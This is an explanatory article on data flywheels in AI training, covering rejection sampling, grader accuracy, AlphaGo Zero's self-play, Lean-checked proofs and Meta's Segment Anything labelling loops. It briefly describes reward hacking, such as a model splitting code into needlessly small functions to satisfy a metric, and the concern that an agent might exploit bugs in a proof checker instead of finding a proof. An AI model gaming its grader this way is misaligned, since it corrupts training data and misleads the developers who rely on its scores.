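# Data flywheels in AI training: from human examples and grades to machine-made data

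## How a training loop turns human judgement into machine-made data

A data flywheel is a training loop in which each better model produces more or better data for the next one. People start the loop by writing examples, grading answers or setting down rules, and developers train a model on what they supply. Once the model is good enough, developers use it to do part of that work, such as writing or judging candidate answers, and add the best results to the next round of training. The name comes from the heavy wheel in an engine, which is hard to start but keeps turning on its own momentum. Developers have built such loops for board games, image labelling, chat assistants, mathematics, software, office work and robots, with uneven results. The mechanism is easiest to follow in a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

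### Where people enter the training of a language model

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers collect an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet, and repeatedly adjust the model so that it better predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in each passage. Nobody has to grade these predictions, because the passage already contains the right answer. The stage still depends on the people who wrote the text, most of them for some other purpose, and on the data workers who clean and filter it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this cleaning and filtering as labour-intensive. The resulting model is called a base model.

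A base model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use because it only continues text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, gave the right name but then continued with text about state governors, gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3, a model that had been through the later stages of training, gave the name and the dates of the presidency, then stopped.

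Those later stages are called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, people write demonstrations, which are questions paired with good answers, and developers continue the same next-token training on them. The model learns the form of a useful reply, but it trains only on the answer given and gets no information about which other answers would have been nearly as good and which would have been terrible.

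In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and attempts like the low-scoring ones less likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers train a separate model, the reward model, to predict those picks, and it then scores far more answers than people could read. Where a computer can check the result, as in arithmetic or programming, a program can do the scoring by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests. People then write the problems, answer keys and tests, but no longer look at individual attempts. Verma (2026) summarises the whole sequence in *What Broke & Why* by saying that demonstrations teach form, human preferences teach taste, and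 rewards from a program teach judgement.

Demonstrations usually come before reinforcement learning because a score can only favour something the model already does at least occasionally. In the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain explain that a task teaches nothing if every attempt at it fails, or if every attempt succeeds, because the scores then give no reason to prefer one attempt over another. They interviewed people in the business of building training tasks, several of whom wanted a success rate of at least two or three per cent before they would use a task.

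### The loop in five steps

A data flywheel joins these pieces into a cycle.

1. People supply seed data: example answers, grades, or rules that settle what counts as correct.
2. A generator, which is the current model, produces many candidates for each question.
3. A grader scores every candidate. It may be a person, a rule, a test or a model; a model in this role is also called a verifier.
4. Developers select the candidates to keep, usually those with the highest scores.
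5. Developers retrain the model on what they kept, and the retrained model goes back to step 2 as the new generator.

The simplest version is a method called rejection sampling. According to Lambert, successful implementations have generated 10 to 30 or more candidate answers per question, scored them with a reward model, and fine-tuned the language model on the top ones, using the same procedure as for human demonstrations. This turns preferences that people expressed by choosing between answers into thousands of machine-written worked answers. Training data that a model makes in place of a person is called synthetic data.

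Without the fifth step, the process is not a flywheel. A developer can generate twenty answers, score them and show the user the best, a technique called best-of-N sampling. The user gets a better answer, but the model doesn't change, so answering the next question equally well takes just as much computation.

How developers select answers for training can matter a good deal. Lambert gives an example with five questions and four scored answers to each. If developers keep the best answer to every question, each question contributes one training example. If they keep the five highest-scoring answers overall, one question contributes two examples and the question on which the model did worst contributes none, so the next model is not trained on the question where the current one is weakest.

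Reinforcement learning repeats the same steps in much smaller and faster cycles, and it also uses failed attempts, by training the model to avoid them. Barber and Denain report that laboratories combine the methods by saving successful attempts from reinforcement learning and reusing them as demonstrations. The candidates can also be tasks instead of answers. *AgenticQwen* (2026), which trains small models to use software tools, uses the tasks from one round to generate harder tasks for the next, and adds a new task to training only if a strong model can solve it.

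The generator can also be a different, usually stronger, model than the one being trained. Training on its outputs is called distillation. Distillation is cheap and effective, but as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, it requires a stronger model to exist already, so it cannot by itself advance the best systems. A flywheel that advances them needs another source of improvement, and the main candidate is the grader.

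### Handing over generation and handing over grading

A handover is the point where a model takes over a task in the training loop that people used to do. Generation and grading are separate tasks, and their handovers can happen years apart.

Generating examples is easier to hand over to a model than grading them. The model need not match a skilled human writer on average, as long as its output contains enough good candidates for a grader to find. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the policy analyst Toner notes that when people do the grading, a model gets only as many attempts as the developer can pay them to check, and that harder tasks need more specialised and slower graders. Once grading is automatic, the main limit is computing power. Automatic grading is also much cheaper. Lambert puts the cost of a single human preference judgement at a dollar or more, sometimes above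 ten, and one from a leading model at under a cent.

Handing grading over to a machine is riskier, because whatever the grader wrongly accepts becomes training data. Developers also seldom hand over all of it. According to Lambert, models now write most demonstrations, but the leading laboratories still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage, and people still create the benchmarks and reference answers.

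A model may score answers using a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Lambert reproduces one for a request for five mysterious artefacts for a museum exhibition. It has hard rules (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period) and softer principles such as clarity. A language model can also write the rubric. Lambert prints an instruction for a model to draft 7 to 20 criteria from a science question and its reference answer. A model can then apply the rubric to any number of attempts at that question.

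For tasks that involve acting and not just writing, people also build the environment, the simulated or real setting where a model attempts tasks and a grader scores them. Barber and Denain give the example of a copy of the Airbnb website, where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. Much of the human work therefore shifts from writing and marking answers to devising questions, criteria and settings.

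"Data flywheel" also has a business meaning, in which the data come from customers. In *Is knowledge power?*, the economists Hagiu and Wright describe a cycle in which a company with more data makes a better product, which attracts more customers, who supply more data. They add that this does not guarantee a lasting barrier against rivals. Their paper *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (2023) distinguishes learning that pools many customers' data from learning about one customer through repeated use. A business flywheel needs a product that people already want to use, while the training loop can run without customers if it has questions and a grader.

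The two can overlap, and the five steps help to show where. At the coding-tool company Cursor, users do the grading. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) explains how the company turns users' reactions to its coding model into reward signals and releases an improved version as often as every five hours. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a commercial chatbot for which user traffic supplies many of the questions, the model writes candidate replies and a reward model picks among them.

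### Why a model can learn from its own judgement

A model can improve by studying its own output because of the generation-verification gap, the difference between how well it can judge answers and how well it can produce them. People have such gaps too. Toner, a self-described terrible designer, can still tell a professional logo from an amateur one, and managers routinely assess work they could not have done themselves. A sudoku puzzle may take an hour to solve but only a minute or so to check. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) connects the gap in language models with a long-standing idea in computer science, that finding a good solution can take far more computation than verifying one.

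Suppose a model answers a certain type of question correctly one time in five but is fairly good at recognising correct answers. Over twenty attempts, it will produce about four correct answers. If it grades all twenty and developers keep the ones it accepts, the kept set will have a larger share of correct answers than the original twenty. Retraining on the kept set makes the model produce correct answers more often. This turns part of the model's ability to recognise correct answers into an ability to produce them, without adding any facts from outside.

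*Mind the Gap* (2024) defines the gap as, roughly, how much the average quality of a model's outputs improves when they are reweighted by the verifier's scores. It also sets out conditions for self-improvement. The model's attempts must vary, since a model that always gives its single most likely answer leaves nothing to choose between, and the verifier's scores must carry real information about quality. Even then, a retrained model may score higher on a test merely because it has learned the expected format, not because its underlying answers are better.

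The size of the gap varies by task, and it depends less than one might expect on whether the task has a definite answer. Toner's examples are a chemical synthesis and a poem. Whether a proposed reaction will yield a certain substance has a definite answer, but finding out takes a laboratory. A poem that must satisfy formal constraints has no single right answer, yet anyone can quickly check whether it meets them.

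### The arithmetic of the filter

Simple arithmetic shows how good the grader has to be. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, t the rate at which the grader accepts correct candidates, and f the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Out of all candidates, a share pt is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted anyway. The correct share of what developers keep is therefore

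pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

For 1,000 candidates and a grader that accepts 90% of the correct ones, three cases come out as follows.

| Correct candidates (p) | Wrong ones accepted (f) | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Correct share of kept set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 180 | 240 | 43% |
| 20% | 5% | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 60% | 30% | 540 | 120 | 82% |

With a weak generator and a lax grader, more than half of the new training data is wrong, even though filtering has doubled the share that is correct. A stricter grader raises that share to 82%. Keeping the lax grader but improving the generator until 60% of its candidates are correct also raises it to 82%, so a better generator can make up for a worse grader.

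The last two rows match exactly because both changes multiply the odds that a kept answer is correct by six. Those odds equal the odds before filtering, p/(1 − p), multiplied by t/f. Raising the share of correct answers from 20% to 60% multiplies the starting odds by six, and cutting f from 30% to 5% multiplies t/f by six. If t and f are equal, the filter leaves the odds unchanged. Developers would then be training on what amounts to unfiltered output, which researchers associate with model collapse, a loss of quality and variety over repeated rounds.

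Accepting 90% of good candidates and 5% of bad ones is a realistic target. *VisionFoundry* (2026) audited a model that screens synthetic image data and found that it accepted about 91% of good candidates and 3% of bad ones. However, the audit covered only 140 candidates, and the 3% represents a single bad candidate.

Accepting bad answers tends to do more harm than rejecting good ones. If a grader rejects good answers, developers can generate more candidates until they have enough, but the bad answers it accepts will make up the same share of the training set however many candidates they generate. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attributes nearly all the measurable harm from grading errors in one kind of code training to wrong acceptances, so long as enough correct answers remain to fill the training set. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025),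 however, warns against filters that are too strict as well as too lenient. The two positions are probably compatible. Discarding correct answers evenly across all problems does little harm, but a strict grader may well discard the unusual ones, or those to the hardest problems, and more sampling will not necessarily replace them.

The formula also treats f as a fixed average, which makes a model grader look better than it is. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while preference data from models are consistent but biased. A biased grader passes the same kinds of wrong answer every time, and training on those answers makes the generator produce more like them, so f can rise over successive rounds even though the grader has not changed. The extreme case is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task the score was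 meant to measure, for instance by splitting code into needlessly small functions to satisfy a complexity metric.

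## Games and formal proof: where the rules do the grading

The board game Go needs no human grader. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and at the end the rules determine who has won. A program can apply those rules to millions of games without ever accepting a loss as a win. People supplied the first champion-level Go program with examples of good play rather than grades.

### From human games to self-play

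AlphaGo, a Go program from DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. DeepMind first trained a neural network to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it with reinforcement learning. A second network learned to predict the winner from positions in self-play games, in which the program played both sides. Human games were the seed data, and self-play already supplied much of the rest.

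In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues presented AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. AlphaGo Zero used no human games. Its single network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The network starts with random settings, so the first games consist of random moves.

1. Before each move, the program runs a lookahead search of 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows one line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated, and the network evaluates that position.
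2. The program chooses a move according to how many simulations went through it. For the first 30 moves of a game it picks at random in proportion to those counts, which keeps the games varied. After that it plays the move with the highest count.
3. When the game ends, the program applies the rules to find the winner. It stores every position together with the search's move probabilities and the final result.
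4. The training algorithm adjusts the network to match the stored probabilities and results more closely, drawing on positions from the latest 500,000 games.
5. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the production of games, in batches of 25,000.

Within a simulation, the program always follows the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the positions that the search has reached through that move. U is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the network's own probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore begins with moves that the network considers likely, and shifts towards those that turn out well. In step 4, training reduces the quantity

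(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty on large network weights. Here z is the actual result (+1 or −1), v is the network's prediction of it, π is the search's probability for each move and p is the network's.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 20%, but 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations go through it. The search then gives the move a probability of 75%, and training pushes the network's probability towards that figure. The next search starts from this better estimate and explores more promising lines, so it is likely to find better moves again. Unlike rejection sampling, the method keeps the losing side's moves, because the network learns from every position to predict the search's move probabilities and, separately, the game's result.

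AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games. The ratings below come from their tournament between versions and use the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

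| Program | Trained on human games? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Yes, before self-play | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day version | No | 5,185 |
| The same network without search | No | 3,055 |

The last two rows show that, even after 40 days of training, search made the network more than 2,000 points stronger than when it played its most probable move. The network therefore still had much stronger play to learn from.

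To test what human games would have contributed, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict expert moves. It learned faster at first, and it remained better at predicting what human professionals would play and who would win their games. AlphaGo Zero nevertheless became the stronger player, beating it within the first 24 hours of training.

Google DeepMind (2017) attributed AlphaGo Zero's advantage to its freedom from the limits of human knowledge. There is strong evidence that human games were unnecessary, but weaker evidence that they held the program back. In the closest comparison, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but started from human games, by 89 games to 11. However, Master also relied on hand-designed descriptions of the board, so the match can't separate their effect from that of the human games.

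AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences that human players use, and later came to prefer variations that nobody had known. It did not learn ladders, a type of capturing sequence that human beginners learn early, until much later in its training.

### Why the rules of Go are enough

People still supplied some knowledge. Silver and colleagues list the legal moves, the effect of each move on the board, the scoring of finished games, the grid shape of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position makes no difference to the game. The Chinese, Japanese and Korean rules do not give a well-defined score if a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries, so the developers used the Tromp–Taylor rules for self-play.

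With this information the program can work out the consequences of any move exactly, which makes the lookahead search possible. Self-play also keeps the tasks from being hopeless or trivial, because the opponent is always as strong as the program itself and one side wins every game. The tasks therefore get harder at the same pace as the program improves.

The developers did let the network do a little of the grading. To save computing power, the program resigned games that it predicted it would lose, so a prediction, rather than the rules, decided the result of those games. The developers checked these predictions by having the program play 10% of games to the end regardless, and set the threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations were in games the program could have won.

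*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a more general version of the same approach that learned chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) as well as Go. In all three games, one side's gain is the other's loss and both players see the whole board. Silver and colleagues say their method applies most directly to games of this kind.

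### Formal proof and the shortage of problems

Mathematics has a similarly strict grader in Lean, a programming language in which people can write definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. If a step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof. A model can therefore attempt a proof thousands of times and learn from the attempts that pass, without a mathematician reading any of them. Proofs in ordinary language can't be checked this way, so they need a different kind of grader.

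Go also provides an endless supply of suitable tasks, which a proof system lacks. Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, and the opponent improves automatically. A proof system needs a new statement of suitable difficulty each time. A computer could produce trivial true statements forever (2 + 3 = 5, 2 + 4 = 6), but practising on them would teach it almost nothing. People have written many worthwhile problems, but nearly all of them are in ordinary language.

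AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, gets round the shortage by translating problem statements into Lean. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how the company fine-tuned its general language model, Gemini, to do this. Translating a statement doesn't require a solution. A second model then searches for a proof using the reinforcement learning method from AlphaZero. It is trained on each proof that Lean accepts, which helps it with harder problems.

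Google DeepMind started with about one million problems in ordinary language. *Artificial intelligence* (2025), Nature Asia's press release for the *Nature* paper, reports that 80 million formal statements were used in training. That is an average of 80 formal versions of each problem, and many must have been inexact. The translator's success rate on a single attempt was 60%, according to *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, a summary of the paper on the education site DAIR.AI Academy.

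Thomas Hubert, one of the leaders of the project, said in the news article *DeepMind's latest* that there are many ways to make use of approximate translations. One reason they are useful is that a mistranslated problem is usually still a mathematical statement that is either true or false. AlphaProof tries both to prove and to disprove each statement it receives, and any proof or disproof that Lean verifies is a sound example for the model to learn from. Translation errors are much less harmful than grading errors because they change which problem the system practises on but don't put false proofs into the training data.

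Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof and a separate geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest in the contest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, equivalent to a silver medal and one point short of gold. The comparison with the contestants is loose because students have two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems took up to three days on some problems.

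For the contest itself, people translated the six problems into Lean by hand, presumably because a translation error that is harmless among 80 million practice statements would ruin an exam question. AlphaProof kept training during the contest. It generated variations of each problem, proved those it could, and learned from them until it could solve the original.

### Translating whole bodies of mathematics

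By 2026 AI agents were translating complete proofs as well as statements, including work that human teams had expected to take years. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude followed a simplified account of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof and wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. That is more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main human-written library of mathematics in Lean.

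The agents had a little human help. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, occasionally told them which part to do next. Their first attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Peng's group at Columbia University that maps which theorems depend on which and lets agents search for results they can reuse. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had been leading a human effort to formalise the theorem, notes in his post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), that the agents' proof completed a 20-year-old list of 100 challenges for the field.

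The pace then increased. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how 1,000 agents reproduced the Fermat proof with general tools and a shared database. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this took 30 hours.

The company Axiom Math took on a much longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and the original proof that their list is complete fills about 15,000 pages by some 100 mathematicians. According to *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The team found many small errors in the published arguments and had to resolve 34 departures that were more noteworthy.

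Han (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that a team led from Tsinghua University used an AI system to formalise four of the major theorems in the same classification in about seven months. One of them, the Feit–Thompson theorem, had earlier taken 15 people six years to formalise. The system still stops and hands doubtful cases to a person.

These projects produce a large amount of checked mathematics, but there is no public evidence that Anthropic or Axiom has trained a model on it. Anthropic presents its Fermat proof as a step towards checking the mathematical literature and reducing referees' work. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* (2026), which covers a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, presents the 16 million lines as a library that researchers and agents can import into new proofs. Agents can build on such a library without any change to the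 model behind them, so the library grows without retraining, the last step of a data flywheel.

The step would not be hard to add, and smaller systems already include it. *AIProver* (Ganesh, 2026) describes a translator trained on 58,900 examples from existing formal libraries and a textbook. Automatic checks then score its own translations, and reinforcement learning uses the scores to improve the translator.

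### What a proof checker cannot check

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement is the one its author had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with a plausible two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

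That mistake would soon be noticed, because Lean would reject any attempted proof of a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. For instance, if the file covered only the case n = 3, Lean would accept a correct proof of that case without warning that the rest of the theorem was missing.

Gaps between paper and code are common. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by one of its models, 290 of them with a Lean statement and proof by Buzzard's count. In about 38 of the 290, the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result. Lean still seems to have been a useful filter, since none of the three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign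 error had Lean code.

A statement is easier to check when more of the vocabulary it needs already exists. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to check because Mathlib contains a version that people have examined, and Anthropic used a program to confirm that its own statement matched. The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check. Understanding Axiom's statement means reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He thinks the existence of the proof is the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have left a real group off the list and made the proof fail.

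Lean can therefore grade only part of the loop. It grades proofs almost perfectly, but a translator also needs a grade for faithfulness to the original, which requires the fallible judgement that formal proof otherwise avoids. A translator trained only on Lean's grades could improve its score by writing statements that are easy to prove, so AIProver includes a separate check of meaning. Training raised the share of theorems for which at least one of four attempts was faithful from 15.7% to 36.7%, but the improved model still failed on most of them. Google DeepMind similarly warns that although Lean has checked the proofs in *Formal Papers*, its collection of AI-translated research, people still need to verify that the statements match the originals.

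The checker can also have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that AI models helped find several in Lean and similar programs during 2026. This raised the worry that an agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof, which would be reward hacking. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an agent try this without being told to. He wrote a new checker and formally verified it, and mathematicians used it that November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

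Lean cannot be used to determine whether a statement is worth proving. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argue that a formal proof of a theorem nobody doubted is valuable only if people go on to use it, and they expect little further use for the code of Anthropic's Fermat proof. They cite an earlier case, in which the company Math, Inc. formalised results on sphere packing while a human team was still working on them. The team tried to tidy up the machine-written code but found it easier to discard it and start again. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues accept that formal checking mattered a great deal for OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, because the written proof was mostly incomprehensible and the Lean version left little doubt that it was right.

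A model can learn from an ugly proof as long as it is valid, so code that mathematicians would throw away might still be good training data. For a training loop, the choice of problems matters more than the elegance of the proofs. Somebody had thought each of AlphaProof's million starting problems worth posing, but a system that invented its own problems without limit would need some other way to tell an interesting theorem from a pointless one.

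## Image labelling: people correct, then check, then step back

Outlining the objects in a photograph has no strict grader like the rules of Go or Lean. No program can confirm that an outline of a dog follows the dog's edge, so a person has to check it. Between 2023 and 2025, Meta built three versions of a labelling loop for this task. At first, people mostly corrected outlines drawn by a model. Later they also checked outlines, and Meta eventually trained models on their recorded checks, and these models took over most of the checking.

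### Why outlining by hand is slow

Image segmentation means deciding which pixels in an image belong to an object. The result is a mask, which follows the object's exact shape, unlike a bounding box, which is a rectangle around it. Photo editors use masks to cut people out of backgrounds, and conservationists use them to track animals in camera footage. Very few of the many photographs on the internet come with masks, so developers can't collect training data for segmentation the way they collect text for a language model.

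Drawing a mask by hand means tracing an object's whole outline. Comparisons in *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) imply about 90 seconds for each mask in COCO, a standard dataset from 2014, and about 7 seconds for a bounding box. At 90 seconds per mask, an image with 100 objects would take two and a half hours.

People also disagree about where an object's edges are. The usual measure of agreement between two masks is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If two masks of 100 pixels each share 90 pixels, their IoU is 90/110, or 82%. Earlier studies found an IoU of 85–91% between human annotators.

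### The first Segment Anything loop

Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) draws a mask for whatever a user clicks on. Its developers trained it in a loop they called a data engine. They started with a version of SAM trained on public segmentation datasets and then worked through three stages.

| Stage | What people did | Masks collected | Human time per mask | Times SAM was retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
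| Assisted manual | Clicked on objects and corrected SAM's masks | 4.3 million | 34 seconds, falling to 14 | 6 |
| Semi-automatic | Outlined objects without a confident automatic mask | 5.9 million | 34 seconds | 5 |
| Fully automatic | Nothing | 1.1 billion | None | – |

In the assisted stage, professional annotators clicked on an object, SAM drew a mask in their browser, and the annotators corrected it with more clicks or a brush and eraser. They started with the most prominent objects and were advised to move on to the next image once a mask took more than 30 seconds. When they had produced enough masks, the developers dropped the public datasets and retrained SAM on the new masks alone. As SAM improved, the time per mask fell to 14 seconds and the average number of masks per image rose from 20 to 44.

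In the semi-automatic stage, the developers filled in the masks they could generate with confidence and asked people to outline the remaining, less conspicuous objects. The time per mask went back up to 34 seconds, even though SAM had improved, because people no longer had any easy objects to label.

Even 14 seconds per mask is too slow for a very large dataset. *Segment Anything without Supervision* (2024) gives a labelling time of over 30 minutes for an image with more than 100 masks, although 100 masks at 14 seconds each would take about 23 minutes.

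In the automatic stage, the developers prompted SAM with a grid of 32 × 32 points on each image. A point on a shirt could refer to the shirt or to the person wearing it, so SAM could return several masks for one point. The developers kept only masks that SAM predicted would have a high IoU with the true outline, and dropped any that changed shape when the threshold for counting a pixel as part of the object moved slightly up or down. They then removed duplicates, which left about 100 masks per image.

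SAM was therefore both the generator and the main grader, and no person looked at most of the results. As a test, annotators corrected all the masks in 500 random images, about 50,000 masks. In 94% of cases, the original and corrected masks had an IoU above 90%. That looks better than the agreement between two people, but the comparison favours SAM because the annotators edited its masks with its help instead of drawing their own from scratch. The test also covered only the masks SAM had drawn, not the objects it had missed.

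Training results provide stronger evidence. Mintun and colleagues found that, across 23 datasets, a model trained only on the automatic masks scored about half an IoU point lower than one trained on masks from all three stages. They considered the loss small enough to leave the human-made masks out of the released dataset. Adding more automatic data of the same kind had also stopped helping much, since training on a random tenth of the images, with about 100 million masks, gave results comparable to training on the full set.

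### Human checkers for video

SAM 2 follows an object through a video and produces a mask for every frame in which it appears. According to *SAM 2* (2024), annotators using the original SAM needed 37.8 seconds per frame. For the dataset's average clip of 14 seconds, labelled at six frames per second, that comes to about 53 minutes per object. An early version of SAM 2, which could carry a mask from one frame to the next, cut the time to 7.4 seconds per frame. The full model, which people could correct with an occasional click, cut it to 4.5 seconds, or about six minutes per object.

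A separate group of people checked every masklet the annotators made and sent the unsatisfactory ones back for repair. They also checked masklets that SAM 2 had generated on its own from a grid of points. These automatic masklets make up most of the final dataset, which has 451,700 of them and 190,900 that annotators made with the model's help.

The many automatic masklets raised accuracy on the project's own validation videos by only 0.7 points, compared with 3.7 points for the last batch of human-corrected masklets, though the developers added the automatic ones last, when there was probably less room for improvement. The rejected masklets showed where the model failed, and annotators corrected a sample of them for training. For the validation and test videos, the developers went back to the slow frame-by-frame method so that they wouldn't be judging SAM 2 against outlines made with its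 help.

### SAM 3 and its two checks

SAM 3, released in November 2025, takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every matching object in an image or video. Labelling data for this is harder, because an annotator has to know what the phrase means and search the whole picture for matches. Some phrases are also ambiguous. A "mouse" may be an animal or a computer accessory, and a "mirror" may or may not include its frame. Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026) cites the time and cost of masking every instance as a reason for building a new data engine.

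Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe a pipeline with five steps.

1. A model writes a caption for an image and extracts noun phrases from it.
2. Another model draws candidate masks for each phrase.
3. In the mask check, a checker accepts or rejects each mask, depending on whether it matches the phrase and is well drawn.
4. In the completeness check, a checker decides whether the accepted masks cover every instance of the phrase. If the object isn't in the image at all, the correct number of masks is zero.
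5. People repair the cases that fail the completeness check by adding, removing or editing masks.

In phase 1, people did both checks, and each person worked on only one. An existing object detector and SAM 2 supplied the candidate masks. This phase produced 4.3 million image-phrase pairs, which the developers used to train the first version of SAM 3. The developers also now had a large record of people's accept-or-reject decisions.

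In phase 2, the developers used those decisions to fine-tune Llama 3.2, a Meta language model that can also process images, as a checker. The checker receives an image with the candidate masks or boxes marked on it, along with a short version of the human guidelines, and picks an answer from a multiple-choice list. The repair work supplied more training examples, since a hand-drawn mask is an example of a good mask and a finished repair is an example of a complete set. The developers first trained a shared checker on over 200 million examples from both tasks, then made a separate version for each task using roughly 10 million of the best human labels.

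The model checkers roughly doubled the pipeline's throughput. Phase 2 added 122 million image-phrase pairs, and the developers retrained SAM 3 six times during that phase. Most of the pairs need no masks because they name something that isn't in the image. Such pairs make up 88.5% of the combined dataset from the first three phases, so the growth from 4.3 million is less dramatic than it looks.

Many of these absent phrases are deliberately difficult. For a picture of a "gray Siamese cat", the pipeline might propose "tabby cat" or "Chihuahua", and it keeps such a phrase only if the current SAM 3 wrongly draws a mask for it. New phrases therefore have to be difficult for a better model each time, much as a self-play program always faces an opponent of its own strength. In a test on a smaller training run, adding 30 of these phrases per image raised SAM 3's score on Meta's main benchmark from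 28 to 43 out of 100. The score combines how well the model judges whether the object is present with how well its masks fit.

Phase 3 extended the dataset to 15 sources of images and text, and to rarer concepts from a catalogue with 22.4 million entries. Models did most of the checking while people repaired the failures. The developers retrained SAM 3 seven times and the checking models three times, and added 19.5 million pairs. They then ran the mature pipeline without people, which produced a synthetic dataset of 39 million images and 1.4 billion masks.

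Phase 4 moved to video, and people went back to checking everything, verifying all 467,000 masklets in 52,500 videos. In a comparison on video, people took 40% longer when they started by checking SAM 3's masklets than when they started from scratch, but they ended up with 9% more objects. A related Meta project, *SAM 3D* (2025), also combined people and models to label the three-dimensional shape, texture and pose of objects in photographs.

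### Where the time went

Carion and colleagues timed four ways of labelling the same images with specialised food and drink terms. Neither SAM 3 nor the model checkers had trained on this subject.

| Method | Average time per image-phrase pair | When the object is present | When it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People draw all the masks | 90 s | 236 s | 71 s |
| People start from SAM 3's masks | 86 s | 205 s | 70 s |
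| People do both checks, then repair | 50 s | 207 s | 30 s |
| Models do both checks, people repair | 23 s | 152 s | 6 s |

Giving people the model's masks to work from saved only four seconds per pair. Splitting the job into two checks and a repair saved another 36 seconds, with people still doing all the work. Replacing the human checkers with models saved another 27 seconds.

Most of the time saved by model checkers came from pairs where the object wasn't in the picture. An annotator may have to look up an unfamiliar food before ruling it out, whereas a model can usually do so without human help. When the object is present, someone often still has to fix the masks, and the time fell by only about a quarter. These pairs make up 11.5% of the total but account for about 17 of the remaining 23 seconds, so labelling speed now depends mostly on how quickly people can fix masks.

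### How good the model checkers are

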